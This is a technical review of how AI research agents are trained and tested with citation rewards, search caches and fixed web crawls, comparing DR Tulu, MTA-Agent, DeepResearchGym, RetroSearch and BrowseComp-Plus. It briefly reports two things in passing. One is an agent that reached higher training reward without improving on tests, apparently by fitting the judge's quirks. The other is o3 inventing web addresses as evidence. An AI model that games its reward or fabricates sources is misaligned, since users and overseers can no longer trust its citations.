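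These rules are stricter than the training reward because partial support earns nothing toward recall, and the judge assesses each citation separately, so padding can lower precision. The judge is also a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so higher scores are less likely to reflect just the training judge's quirks. Shao and colleagues saw evidence of that risk when they started reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning stage. The agent reached a higher training reward but did much worse on the tests.

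| Model | Citation precision | Citation recall | Overall SQAv2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with DR Tulu's search tools | 53.7 | 40.3 | 57.2 |
| DR Tulu after fine-tuning | 65.3 | 51.6 | 72.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,000 | 90.6 | 76.1 | 86.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,900 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 86.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 4,000 | 90.5 | 71.6 | 88.3 |

Citation precision rose by 25.2 points and citation recall by 20.0 between the fine-tuned model and the final checkpoint at step 4,000. The model's download page, *rl-research's DR Tulu 8B*, lists steps 1,000 and 1,900 as the earlier releases. The step 1,000 figures come from the November 2025 announcement, which doesn't name the checkpoint but appears to report scores for the first release.

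Precision reached its final level by step 1,000, after 650 steps with the citation reward and 350 without it. Recall had also improved by then, and by more than its final gain. It later fell by 4.5 points, while the overall score rose because the answers met more of the rubric criteria and contained less irrelevant material. The fall is consistent with the decline that led the developers to restore the citation reward, but restoring it for 650 steps did not bring recall back to its earlier level. With only 100 questions, changes of two or three points between checkpoints could be chance.

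The gains over the fine-tuned model are too large for that explanation, but they don't show how much the citation reward contributed. The rubrics changed the agent's behaviour at the same time, and some of them dealt with citations. Shao and colleagues did not train a comparison model that lacked the citation reward from the start.

Comparisons with commercial agents may also make DR Tulu look better than it should. OpenAI's deep research agent had a precision of 77.4 and a recall of 43.1 on the same test. DR Tulu supplies the snippet behind each citation, but OpenAI's agent gives only a web address. Shao and colleagues therefore fetched its cited pages afterwards with Jina, a commercial page reader, and gave that text to the judge. Blocked or changed pages could lower OpenAI's score but not DR Tulu's. DR Tulu's recall of 71.6 means that the snippets it captured fully supported about 72%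 of its claims, but a reader who opens the cited pages may find less support.

### Removing the citation reward

To test the effect of switching off the citation reward, Shao and colleagues made two copies of the model at step 650. They trained one with the reward and one without it to step 1,300, using otherwise the same settings. The copy trained without the reward scored slightly higher on average across four tests of long answers.

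| Training from step 650 to 1,300 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | SQAv2 | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With citation reward | 42.7 | 71.0 | 86.4 | 42.1 | 60.6 |
| Without citation reward | 44.7 | 71.9 | 86.7 | 41.4 | 61.2 |

They conclude that the rubrics, rather than the citation reward, drive the gains in this phase of training. That is a fair conclusion about overall answer quality, but the evidence about citations is weaker because the comparison gives only overall scores. Citation precision and recall together make up half of the SQAv2 score, so a collapse would have been visible. If recall alone had fallen by 20 points, the overall score would have dropped by five. A smaller decline could easily go unnoticed. Between steps 1,000 and 4,000 of the main run, recall fell by 4.5 points while the overall score rose by 1.6.

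Both copies had also trained with the citation reward for 650 steps before they split, so the comparison can't show whether the agent would have learned to cite well without it. The comparison was also too short to rule out a slow decline. In the main run, the developers restored the reward only after 2,700 steps without it.

Together with the checkpoint scores, the result suggests that citation quality can hold up for several hundred steps after the reward stops but may decline over thousands. A developer with a limited budget for judge calls might do better to score citations occasionally throughout training than to score every rollout early on and none later. Shao and colleagues did not test this schedule.

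### Failed searches and a different page reader

Google search also failed several times during the run because the developers ran out of Serper credits, and every search returned an error until they bought more. The main outage came just after step 1,000. The agent's reward fell, its outputs became shorter, and it made more tool calls because it kept retrying.

Training nevertheless recovered. Between steps 1,000 and 1,900, the HealthBench score rose from 43.7 to 50.2 and the ResearchQA score from 71.1 to 74.3. Shao and colleagues describe their training as somewhat robust to tool errors. However, citation precision and recall on SQAv2 both fell by about two points over the same period. The outage may not have caused this drop, since the citation reward was off throughout and there was no uninterrupted run for comparison.

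A complete outage also disrupts GRPO less than the random fetch failures in the previous section, because it affects every rollout in a group. The agent probably still had some sources during the outage, since the paper search runs on Semantic Scholar, a separate service.

An error message is also easy to recognise. If a search returns a plausible page with outdated facts, the agent has no obvious reason to try again. The outage is therefore poor evidence of how an agent would cope with page drift.

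Shao and colleagues used Crawl4AI as the page reader in training to save money, but tested with Jina so that their results would be comparable with earlier work. They also tested the trained model with Crawl4AI to see whether the change mattered.

| Page reader in testing | HealthBench | ResearchQA | SQAv2 | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl4AI, as in training | 54.2 | 76.4 | 87.8 | 45.4 | 66.0 |
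| Jina | 54.0 | 75.6 | 87.2 | 45.3 | 65.5 |

No score changed by more than a point, which is less than scores can change when a test is repeated. In the main results, which also used Jina, DR Tulu scored 88.3 on SQAv2 and 52.8 on HealthBench. It seems safe to train with the cheaper reader if the aim is good answers overall.

The comparison of the two page readers is a weak test of citations. Shao and colleagues report citation scores for only one of the four tests, SQAv2, where the agent uses the paper search 90% of the time and so rarely needs the page reader. On DeepResearchBench, web search and browsing make up about 55% of tool use, but the reported score covers comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability rather than citations. Both readers also open the same live pages, whereas an agent that moves from a fixed corpus to the live web would face different documents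 and a different search engine as well as different page formatting.

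## Fetch caches: storing search results and pages during training

DR Tulu's captured text protected the scores of finished rollouts, but new rollouts still depended on live search, and the search services' rate limits limited the speed of training. A fetch cache helps with both problems by storing tool responses and returning them when an agent sends the same query or address again. The second rollout to send a query then gets the same results as the first, almost instantly and without a search fee.

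The four training systems in this section use caches differently. None has a judge that checks whether sources support claims, so their results mostly concern speed and answer accuracy. We have to infer the effect a cache would have on a citation reward from the way the cache works.

### One request from query to expiry

Suppose an agent is researching the bridge from the first section and searches for "Lorry ban Old Bridge". A typical cache handles the request as follows:

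1. The software normalises the query, which means removing differences that don't matter, such as capital letters and extra spaces. The result is the key.
2. It looks for the key in the store.
3. If it finds an entry (a hit), it returns the saved response.
4. If it doesn't (a miss), it either sends the request to the live web or gives the agent an error.
5. After a live request, it checks the response and saves it under the key.
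6. When an entry reaches a set age, it expires, and the next request for it is a miss.

Normalising keys can go too far. *MTA-Agent* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lower-cases every part of its keys, including web addresses. Capital letters can matter in the part of an address after the domain name, so two different pages could share a key. The agent would then cite one page after reading the other.

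A key can also omit settings that affect the results. The search tool in *InfoAgent* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses US English settings by default and Chinese settings for Chinese tests. If the key left out the region, a search with Chinese settings could return results saved from one with US settings.

Rollouts for the same question often start together, so eight of them may send the same query before the first response arrives. Unless the software makes the other seven wait for the first response, all eight miss the cache and may receive different results.

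### Why rollouts repeat requests

Rollouts in a group start from the same question and the same model, so their first searches tend to be alike. In one InfoAgent question, the agent must find which baseball team a pitcher debuted for, given only clues to who he is. One clue is that he was born in a Virginia county that Congress returned to the state in 1846 and that was renamed in 1920. The agent's first query, "Virginia county returned to Virginia in 1846 renamed in 1920", nearly copies the clue, and another rollout would probably start with a similar query.

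Later queries depend more on the agent's reasoning. In this rollout, it tries "third in saves 1950s nearly twenty saves" and then "born 1930 Arlington Virginia baseball", which leads to the Wikipedia page of the pitcher Bill Dailey. Other rollouts might reach the same page through different queries, so a cache of pages can still be useful.

InfoAgent's training made five passes through 5,700 questions, with eight rollouts per question in each pass, so the model attempted each question 40 times. If all eight rollouts in a group send the same query one after another, the last seven can hit the cache. Over all five passes, 39 of the 40 rollouts can if the entry doesn't expire. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues write that rollouts in a group often share most of their queries and that the hit rate is commonly high, but give no figure. DR Tulu's agent often phrased its queries differently, so hit rates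 probably vary a lot between agents.

### What a ten-minute expiry saves

The best figures on repeated requests come from deployed agents rather than training. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyses a day of traffic. A question-answering agent made 373,678 searches, and the 27% of distinct queries that occurred more than once accounted for 67.3% of them. An office assistant fetched web pages 4,389 times, and the 24% of addresses it fetched more than once accounted for 64% of those fetches.

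A cache with a ten-minute expiry removed 35.2% of repeated searches and 11.65% of repeated fetches. Queries that occurred only once made up 32.7% of all searches, or about 122,000. They were also 73% of the distinct queries, so there were about 167,000 distinct queries and 206,000 repeats. Removing 35.2% of the repeats saves about 73,000 searches, or 19% of the total, which agrees with the reported 19.3% saving in search time.

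The figures for fetches are less consistent. By the same calculation, the cache removed about 270 fetches, or 6% of the total, yet Chang and colleagues report a 16.5% reduction in fetch time. To account for this, each removed fetch would have had to take about seven seconds, compared with an average of 2.7 seconds. Either those fetches were unusually slow or the 11.65% is a percentage of a different total.

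A ten-minute cache lifetime is a poor choice for training, though it may suit a service whose users want recent information. DR Tulu's training steps took about 25 minutes on average, so entries could expire while a group was still running. It would be better to let entries expire between groups.

### Four caches compared

| System | What it stores | How it matches requests | What it does on a miss |
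|---|---|---|---|
| InfoAgent | All intermediate results of each request | Repeated requests; exact rule not given | Searches or fetches live |
| MTA-Agent | Responses from data creation and earlier training | Most similar key, if similarity exceeds 0.75 | Returns an error |
| WeAgent-MMSearch | Successful search responses and their provenance | Exact match after normalising | Searches live |
| MM-VeriAgent | Tool outputs from five teacher rollouts per sample | Same sample and same tool | Runs the tool |

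InfoAgent keeps its cache in Redis, a database that holds data in memory for fast access. Its search tool does more than pass on search results. It opens the pages behind them, selects relevant passages, and has GPT-4o-mini write a snippet of up to 60 words about each page. Because the cache holds the intermediate results, a new query that leads to a known page should need only a new snippet. (The search agent REDSearcher also reuses cached pages.)

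A cache miss in InfoAgent can go to a paid search service or to the developers' own tool. The paid services handle about 15% of requests, mainly to keep a few slow searches from holding up training. The same query could return different results depending on which service handles it, and the cache would then give later rollouts the results from whichever service handled it first.

*WeAgent-MMSearch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that answers questions using text and images from the web. Its cache collects successful search responses during data creation and training. The rollout machines all read the same stable snapshot of the cache, which the developers refresh periodically so that it doesn't become a fixed corpus.

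### Matching by tool, by exact query or by similarity

A cache can cover every possible request if there are few enough of them. *MM-VeriAgent* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to detect misleading posts that combine an image and text. The agent has nine tools, including a detector of AI-generated images and a Google search. It chooses only which tool to call, and the software takes that tool's input from the post, so the post and the tool's name are enough to identify a request.

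Before training, a teacher model, GPT-5-mini, attempted each training sample five times while the software saved the tool outputs. The cache hit rate during training was then 100%, and the time per sample fell from 40.3 to 6.5 seconds, not counting the teacher's attempts. Full coverage was feasible because 2,000 samples and nine tools make only 18,000 combinations.

Free-form web queries have no such limit. If a cache for the baseball question matched only on the question and the word "search", it would return the results about Virginia counties every time, so the agent could never search for the pitcher.

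Li and colleagues argue that their cache is valid because each output depends only on the tool and the post. That is true of an image detector, but Google can return different results for the same text a month later. They acknowledge that tools whose outputs change over time would need a versioned cache.

MTA-Agent, which answers questions about images, can run entirely on saved responses. If no key matches exactly, the software uses the most similar key, as long as its cosine similarity is above 0.75. Cosine similarity compares two texts as lists of numbers, and identical texts score 1.

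Similar keys can stand for quite different requests. MTA-Agent's keys usually combine the query with the question the agent is trying to answer. Suppose the question has 30 different words, and two queries about it each add five words, with none in common. If similarity is based on word counts and covers the whole key, the keys share 30 of their 35 words, so their similarity is 30/35 = 0.86 and they would match. Under this measure, any question more than three times as long as the query causes the same problem.

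MTA-Agent probably uses a more sophisticated text representation and may compare the parts of the key differently, so this calculation only illustrates the risk. The risk is greater for page requests, where the key combines an address with the question. A near match could return another page's text under the requested address. A judge that reads the captured text might then approve a claim that the cited page doesn't support.

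Even so, training on saved responses worked fairly well for answer accuracy. The eight-billion-parameter model averaged 36.58% across six tests before training, 46.34% after training on saved responses, and 48.66% after training with live tools. Saved responses therefore gave about four fifths of the gain from live training. The run had 100 steps of 64 questions, with eight rollouts per question and up to six tool calls per rollout, so the cache could replace up to 307,000 live calls. Peng and colleagues did not measure whether the answers cited their sources faithfully.

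### Cited evidence in cached training

MM-VeriAgent's reward includes a term for cited evidence. The agent lists the tool outputs that justify its verdict, and the reward measures their overlap with a reference list. If the agent cites an image caption and a web search, while the reference contains the caption and an image detector's output, the overlap is one item out of three. The agent receives this part of the reward only if it also identifies the right type of misinformation.

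Without the evidence term, accuracy on the four-way classification fell from 70.4% to 66.1%. This accuracy measures the answers, so it doesn't show how much the citations improved. A cache suits this kind of reward because the tool outputs stay fixed and no judge is needed. The reward would be harder to use for web research, where many pages may support the same claim and a reference list could leave out good ones.

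WeAgent-MMSearch provides a more direct measurement, although for images rather than web pages. In a test of 150 tasks, the agent names the retrieved image that supports its answer, and a judge compares it with the intended image. The share of answers that cited an image rose from 14.00% before reinforcement learning to 20.67% afterwards. Among those answers, the share citing the right image rose from 47.62% to 87.10%, or from about 10 of 21 to 27 of 31. The reward depended only on the answer's correctness and format. Liu and colleagues did not train a version without the cache, so these results don't show whether caching contributed to the improvement.

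### What a citation record must contain

MTA-Agent's cache files contain only keys and responses, which are enough to repeat an agent's search but not to recompute a citation score.

| What to save | Why |
|---|---|
| Address, before and after redirects | To identify the page that a reader would open |
| Time of retrieval | To tell an outdated page from an unsupported claim |
| Raw page and status code | To extract the text again and recognise errors |
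| Extracted text | To show what the agent and the judge read |
| Position of the passage | To find the evidence for the claim |
| Content hash | To detect changes in the page or the stored copy |
| Version of the extractor | To explain why the same page produced different text |
| Version, instructions and settings of the judge | To repeat the scoring procedure |

The record also needs to include the claim, its citations and the judge's original verdict, so the verdict is still available if the provider retires the judge. The position of the passage shows whether the evidence was beyond the part of the page that the judge read.

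A content hash is a short code calculated from data, and even a small change in the data produces a different code. Advertisements can change a page's hash every time the page loads, so it helps to save a separate hash of the extracted text.

Extraction may also involve a language model. InfoAgent's snippets are summaries written by GPT-4o-mini, and some of MTA-Agent's entries are summaries written for a particular question. A judge that reads only the summary checks the claim against another model's account of the page. Checking whether that account is accurate requires the raw page.

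Web archives already have a suitable file format for much of this material. WARC, short for Web ARChive, is an international standard (ISO 28500), and both the Wayback Machine and the public web crawl Common Crawl use it. Each record has an identifier, a date and a type:

- A request record contains what the software sent.
- A response record contains what the server returned, including the status code.
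- A conversion record can hold the extracted text.
- A revisit record points to an earlier copy when the page hasn't changed, which saves space.

Request and response records also include the page's address and can include hashes. WARC has no standard fields for claims, passages or verdicts, so a developer could keep these in a separate table that refers to the WARC identifiers.

Some search services take the query in the request body rather than the URL, so the response record alone may not show what the agent searched for. The request may also contain the developer's access key, which must be removed before publication. When a page builds its text with scripts, the server's response may lack the words the agent read, so the cache must also include the extracted text.

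Publishing the responses lets other researchers repeat the training without paying for the searches. Peng and colleagues released their rollout histories for this purpose.

### Stored errors

Suppose the council's website times out when the first rollout opens the notice about lorries. If the software saves the error message as the page's content, every later rollout that cites the notice will lose reward. On the live web, the page would probably have loaded on the next attempt.

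Suppose that 10% of page loads fail at random, and that a failure cuts a rollout's reward from 0.8 to 0.4. With live fetching, citing any good page lowers the reward by 0.04 on average. With a cache that keeps the first response permanently, a tenth of good pages lower the reward by 0.4 every time they are cited, and the others never lower it. The average reduction is still 0.04, but the errors no longer average out for any particular page.

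In a group of four rollouts, two might cite the council's notice and two might cite a newspaper report that supports the claim equally well. The stored error gives the first two an advantage of −1 and the other two an advantage of +1. This repeats whenever the question comes up again, so the agent learns to avoid the council's page.

MTA-Agent filters responses before saving them. It rejects those with fewer than ten characters, those that contain phrases such as "rate limit exceeded" or "timeout", and those that begin with words such as "error" or "invalid". These rules should catch most ordinary tool errors, but they could let through a CAPTCHA page or reject a basketball report that mentions a timeout.

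The filter also removes most responses that report no results. If a search really finds nothing, the cache has no entry for it, and the agent gets an error instead of a message that nothing was found.

Incomplete pages cause a similar problem. InfoAgent couldn't fetch the main text of nearly 15% of websites, so its search tool also uses the search engine's extract of about 20 words. That may be enough for the agent to continue, but a judge that mistakes the extract for the full page could reject a claim that the missing text supports. The cache should therefore label each entry as complete, partial, blocked or missing, and the software should retry incomplete ones.

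WeAgent-MMSearch handles some failures during training rather than in the cache. It tries to repair failed rollouts and excludes the ones it can't repair from the advantage calculation. Together, these measures raised the average answer score from 51.10% to 55.97%, though the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Neither measure detects a stored error page that looks like a normal response.

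### Old and new pages in the same group

When a cache falls back on the live web, rollouts of the same question can get pages from different dates. Suppose the council lifted the lorry ban after the cache saved the notice about it. Two rollouts search for "lorry ban old bridge", hit the cache and cite the ban. Two others search for "can lorries cross old bridge", miss the cache and find a current page that doesn't mention a ban.

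If the first two rollouts earn 0.8 for a fully cited answer and the other two earn 0.4 for a less complete one, the first two get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1. This rewards the agent for wording its query in a way that retrieves an outdated page.

A high hit rate doesn't prevent this. If each of eight rollouts has an independent 90% chance of a hit, the probability that the group contains both hits and misses is

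1 − 0.9^8 − 0.1^8 ≈ 0.57

At a 99% hit rate, the probability is still about 8%. Mixing is harmless if the relevant pages and search results haven't changed, so the problem grows as the cache ages.

A single rollout can also mix old and new material. Liu and colleagues describe their cache as storing search responses. If the agent opens a result on the live web, the page may no longer match the saved snippet.

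Periodic refreshes limit the age difference between saved pages, but they should happen between groups of rollouts. Saving each live response immediately also ensures that later rollouts in the group get the same response to the same request. Neither measure gives every page the same date. To do that, the developer would have to refetch all the saved pages for a question before each group, which would require many of the calls that the cache was meant to avoid.

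### Requests that earlier agents never made

A cache filled by earlier agents contains only what those agents looked for. If a miss returns an error, as in MTA-Agent, a better search strategy may fail because no earlier agent tried it.

Cache misses are likely to become more common during training. InfoAgent repeated its own queries less often as it learned to try different searches. MTA-Agent averaged 2.27 steps before training and 4.28 afterwards. A cache recorded from early rollouts would have the fewest entries for the longer and more varied searches that training is meant to encourage.

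MTA-Agent also stops searching after two failed tool calls in a row. If this rule applied during training on saved responses, two queries in a row without saved responses could end a promising rollout. Training would then encourage the agent to stick to searches that have saved responses.

The test results are consistent with this explanation. On MTA-Agent's own test, training on saved responses raised answer accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 9.0 for live training. The difference is only ten of 178 questions, and responses from near matches could also have caused it. On another test, MMSearch-Plus, training on saved responses did slightly better than live training.

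With a citation reward, partial coverage could also change which sources the agent prefers. If earlier agents usually opened Wikipedia, a new agent that looks for the council's original notice may get an error and lose reward. It would learn to cite Wikipedia even though the original notice is better evidence.

An overall hit rate can hide this problem because the first searches in each rollout are predictable. For example, hit rates of 100%, 90%, 60% and 30% for four successive searches average 70%, although the last search usually misses the cache. Tracking the rate by search number and training step would show where coverage is running out. Sending misses to the live web fills the gaps but brings back search costs and pages from different dates.

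## Web crawls served as fixed search engines: DeepResearchGym, RetroSearch and BrowseComp-Plus

Unlike a fetch cache, which can answer only the requests that earlier agents made, a search engine built over a stored web crawl can rank the saved pages for any query. If the developer changes neither the pages nor the ranking software, a query returns the same results throughout training.

DeepResearchGym, a search service over large public web crawls, fits this section's title most closely. RetroSearch passes live Google results through a store of saved pages. BrowseComp-Plus is a much smaller collection in which people have marked the documents that answer each question. Researchers built all three mainly to test agents, but DeepResearchGym has also been used to train them.

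### How DeepResearchGym searches a crawl

DeepResearchGym offers two collections, ClueWeb22 and FineWeb. ClueWeb22 is a research crawl from 2022 with about 10 billion pages. DeepResearchGym's main tests used part B of ClueWeb22, which holds about 200 million of the most visited pages. FineWeb is filtered English text from Common Crawl. Its original release combined 96 crawls from 2013 to 2024, so a developer who uses FineWeb should record which crawls the index covers.

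The service finds pages by meaning rather than by matching words. It uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Comparing a query with every page would be slow. With 100 million pages and 1,000 numbers per vector, each query would need 100 billion multiplications, and the vectors would take up about 400 gigabytes. DeepResearchGym therefore uses DiskANN, a method that keeps most of the data on disk and examines only a small part of it:

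1. Before any searches, the embedding model computes a vector for each page.
2. DiskANN links each page to a limited number of others, mostly ones with similar vectors, to form a graph.
3. When a query arrives, the same embedding model computes its vector.
4. The search starts from a fixed page and repeatedly moves to linked pages that are closer to the query. It uses compressed vectors in memory to choose the route.
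5. It reads the full vectors of the pages it visits from disk, ranks those pages and returns the best ones.

The agent can also request a page by its URL and get the stored text. A scorer can request the same text later, so changes to the live page can't affect the citation check.

The search is approximate, so it can miss a page that an exhaustive comparison would have found. With the same index it should miss the same page every time, so repeating the search won't average out the error. DiskANN also uses some randomness when it builds the graph, so rebuilding the index from the same pages could change some results. A developer who wants repeatable rewards should save the index and the embedding model as well as the pages. Users of the hosted service depend on its operators to do this.

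### Citation scores with commercial search and with ClueWeb22

DeepResearchGym tested several agents on 1,000 questions from Researchy Questions, a set of real search queries that led people to read many pages. It ran each open agent twice, once with the agent's usual commercial search service and once with ClueWeb22. GPT-4.1-mini judged the reports.

Their citation recall is the share of factual claims that have a citation, whether or not the source supports the claim. Citation precision is the average support for the cited claims, scored as 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. In the first section's bridge example, all three sentences have citations, so recall is 1. If the judge reads each sentence's sources together and gives the ferry sentence 0.5, precision is 2.5/3, or 0.83. Both scores are well above ALCE's for the same answer.

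| Agent | Search | Key points covered | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | Commercial | 60.6 | 89.1 | 94.3 |
| GPT-Researcher | ClueWeb22 | 64.7 | 85.4 | 90.8 |
| OpenDeepSearch | Commercial | 32.9 | 85.9 | 97.8 |
| OpenDeepSearch | ClueWeb22 | 42.8 | 81.3 | 94.8 |

Switching from a commercial search service to ClueWeb22, a crawl from 2022, lowered precision by about four points and recall by about three. These losses are small for such a change, but they come from only two agents, because the other open agents in the comparison produced almost no citations with either kind of search.

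The reports covered more key points with ClueWeb22, but this doesn't show that it is a better search engine. The developers extracted the key points from pages that people had clicked on, and chose ClueWeb22 because it matches this question set well. Questions about recent events would have favoured commercial search.

The averages also hide large differences on individual questions. Citation scores had the weakest correlation between the two kinds of search of any measure, so an agent that cited well on a question with commercial search did not reliably cite well on it with ClueWeb22. Different pages lead the agent to make different claims, which need different support. Some of the differences may also be ordinary variation between runs, especially since most scores were near the maximum and had little room to differ for other reasons.

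This scatter does little harm to a benchmark that ranks agents over 1,000 questions. It matters more for GRPO, which compares rollouts on a single question. The developers did not test whether several rollouts of the same question would rank in the same order under the two kinds of search.

To compare the judge with people, seven of the researchers read pairs of reports on 210 questions and chose the better report in each pair. Their choices agreed strongly with the citation scores, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for both precision and recall (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). However, they chose the better report overall and did not check individual citations. A report with good citations may also be better written, so the result is weak evidence that the judge correctly decides whether a page supports a claim.

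### Training on ClueWeb22 and testing with Google

The clearest training result for DeepResearchGym concerns answer accuracy. In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*, Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues (2026) trained small agents on ClueWeb22 and tested them with live Google results from Serper.

Training started from Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The models were first trained on 6,300 successful rollouts from GPT-4.1-mini, then with reinforcement learning on 10,000 synthetic questions. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

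With this reward, GRPO learns nothing from a question if all the rollouts succeed or all fail. For a question with success probability p and a group of K rollouts, the chance of such a tie is

P(tie) = p^K + (1 − p)^K

Coelho and colleagues used groups of four, so the chance of a tie is 12.5% if p is 0.5 and about 66% if p is 0.9. Other methods often discard tied questions, but a question that is too hard now may become useful once the agent improves. Query recycling puts tied questions back in the pool and removes only questions that have contributed to an update. By the end of training, questions that had tied earlier supplied about three quarters of the groups the agent learned from.

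A fixed corpus makes these changes easier to interpret. If a question stops producing ties, either the agent has changed or the outcomes differ by chance. With live search, Google might also have started returning a page with the answer.

The table gives Pass@1, the percentage of questions answered correctly in a single attempt. It is an average over seven question sets and eight test runs, all with live search.

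| Stage | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.9 | 59.8 |
| After learning from example rollouts | 55.2 | 64.1 |
| After ordinary GRPO | 64.9 | 68.7 |
| After GRPO with query recycling | 66.0 | 71.3 |

Reinforcement learning on the fixed crawl raised accuracy on live search by 10.8 points for the smaller model and 7.2 for the larger one. Most of that gain came from GRPO rather than recycling. The smaller agent roughly matched the best earlier system in the comparison, a seven-billion-parameter agent that scored 66.3.

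We can't tell how much accuracy the agents lost in the move to live search, because Coelho and colleagues report no scores for the same agents on ClueWeb22 and did not train a copy of them on live search. The seven question sets, which include HotpotQA and TriviaQA, ask mostly about facts that rarely change, so using a crawl from 2022 matters less than it would for questions about news or prices.

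The experiment provides no direct evidence about citations, because the reward did not depend on sources and an agent could earn full marks without naming one. The agents also could not open pages and worked only from passages that the search tool returned. The benefit of recycling may not carry over to a citation reward, because a graded score produces fewer exact ties than a reward of 0 or 1.

As with DR Tulu, search fees were probably too small to be the main reason for using a fixed corpus. The main comparison used 84,500 rollouts per training run. With five searches per rollout at DR Tulu's prices, live search would have cost about $320 per run.

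### RetroSearch: saved pages in a live ranking

The research company FutureSearch built RetroSearch to test new models on old tasks without changes in the web affecting the scores. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes 89 tasks, about 40% of which came from the company's work for clients. One task is to find the total number of Class II medical device recalls by the US Food and Drug Administration. Another is to find how many companies went public each year from 1980 to 2024 at an offer price of at least $5.

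The developers collected pages separately for each task. For a list of major cybersecurity incidents, their software first read background material, then searched for ransomware attacks, annual security reports and estimates of financial damage. Each search led to more specific ones. The developers avoided using an agent to choose the pages, because the store might have favoured agents that search similarly. The median number of pages per task ranged from about 10,000 for checking a claim to 111,000 for gathering evidence on a topic.

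When an agent searches, RetroSearch does the following:

1. It sends the query to Google through Serper.
2. It looks for each result in its own store, which includes pages saved for other tasks in the same time window.
3. If a page is missing, it tries archives such as Common Crawl.
4. If it still can't find a copy, it removes the result.
5. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a new snippet from the first 5,096 characters of each remaining page.

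RetroSearch shows the agent only search results whose pages it can supply. Common Crawl fills some of the gaps, but most news sites block its crawler, so tasks about current events depend more on the developers' own stored pages.

RetroSearch therefore fixes the pages but not the search results. As Google adds new pages to its results, the software has to remove more results that aren't in the archives. If the archives hold eight of today's ten results for a query but only five of next year's, the agent would receive five results next year instead of eight, even though no saved page has changed. The agent could also get clues from Google's current ranking about which pages matter in light of later events. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge this and assume the effect is minimal.

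This design works for occasional tests but is less suitable for training. Each new query still needs a live search, so costs and rate limits remain. The snippets could also vary because a language model writes them. A developer could save the filtered results and snippets the first time a query occurs, but this would be a fetch cache, and changes in Google would still affect new queries.

Bosse and colleagues ran the same agents with RetroSearch and with live pages, twice per task, within a two-month period. They gave every agent the same basic search loop.

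| Model | Live pages | RetroSearch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, non-thinking | 0.48 | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, non-thinking | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
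| Mistral Small | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |

The models ranked in almost the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of about 0.92. Nine of the 11 models scored lower with RetroSearch, and the average score fell from 0.385 to 0.354. This looks like a real effect, since random variation would have raised about as many scores as it lowered.

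Missing pages are the most likely cause of the decline. An agent that searches well still fails if the store lacks the page with the answer. Other differences should have made the frozen tasks easier. RetroSearch has no blocked or temporarily broken pages. It may also lack misleading pages that would have fooled an agent on the live web because, as Bosse and colleagues point out, the route to the right answer is easier to predict than the many routes to wrong ones. The overall decline could therefore combine larger effects that partly cancel out.

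The scores also depend partly on sources, because 41 of the 89 tasks require the agent to find a particular source or dataset, or to support a number with an excerpt from a reliable enough source. The averages mix these tasks with the other 48, so they can't show whether source quality changed. None of the tasks measures citation precision or recall across a full report.

### BrowseComp-Plus: marking the evidence in advance

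BrowseComp is OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turns 830 of those questions into a test with its own fixed corpus.

In one question, the agent must identify a publication from before June 2023 about the traditions and science behind a food. One of its three co-authors was an assistant professor in West Bengal, and another has a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*. No single document confirms all these details, so the evidence includes the publication and web pages about two of its authors.

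Chen and colleagues gave the model o3 the questions and answers and asked it to find pages that supported each clue. It provided no evidence for 124 questions. The researchers dropped another 137 because they couldn't read at least one of the cited pages, in some cases because o3 had invented the address. For the remaining 1,005 questions, 14 university students marked the passages that supported each clue and searched for replacements when evidence was missing. They confirmed complete evidence for 830 questions after more than 400 hours of work.

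The corpus also needs pages that look relevant but don't answer the question, called hard negatives. To find them, BrowseComp-Plus used GPT-4o to split each question into about seven simpler queries, then added pages from up to 100 Google results for each query. The final corpus has 100,195 documents. On average, each question has 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 of which contain the final answer, and about 76 negatives.

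When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents for each question, it answered 93.5% correctly. The BrowseComp-Plus corpus therefore contains what an agent needs, unlike the 2018 Wikipedia corpus, which lacked evidence for more than a third of a set of training questions. If an agent fails on BrowseComp-Plus, it probably didn't find the evidence or didn't use it properly.

### The same documents with a different retriever

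Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5 on the same corpus with two retrievers, which are programs that select and rank documents for a query. One, BM25, is an older method that matches words and gives rare words more weight. The other, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, compares meanings through vectors, as DeepResearchGym does. With both, the agent received the first 512 tokens of each of the top five documents for each search.

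| Search available to GPT-5 | Answer accuracy | Searches per question | Evidence documents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 0 | none |
| BM25 | 55.9% | 23.2 | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 70.1% | 21.7 | 79.0% |

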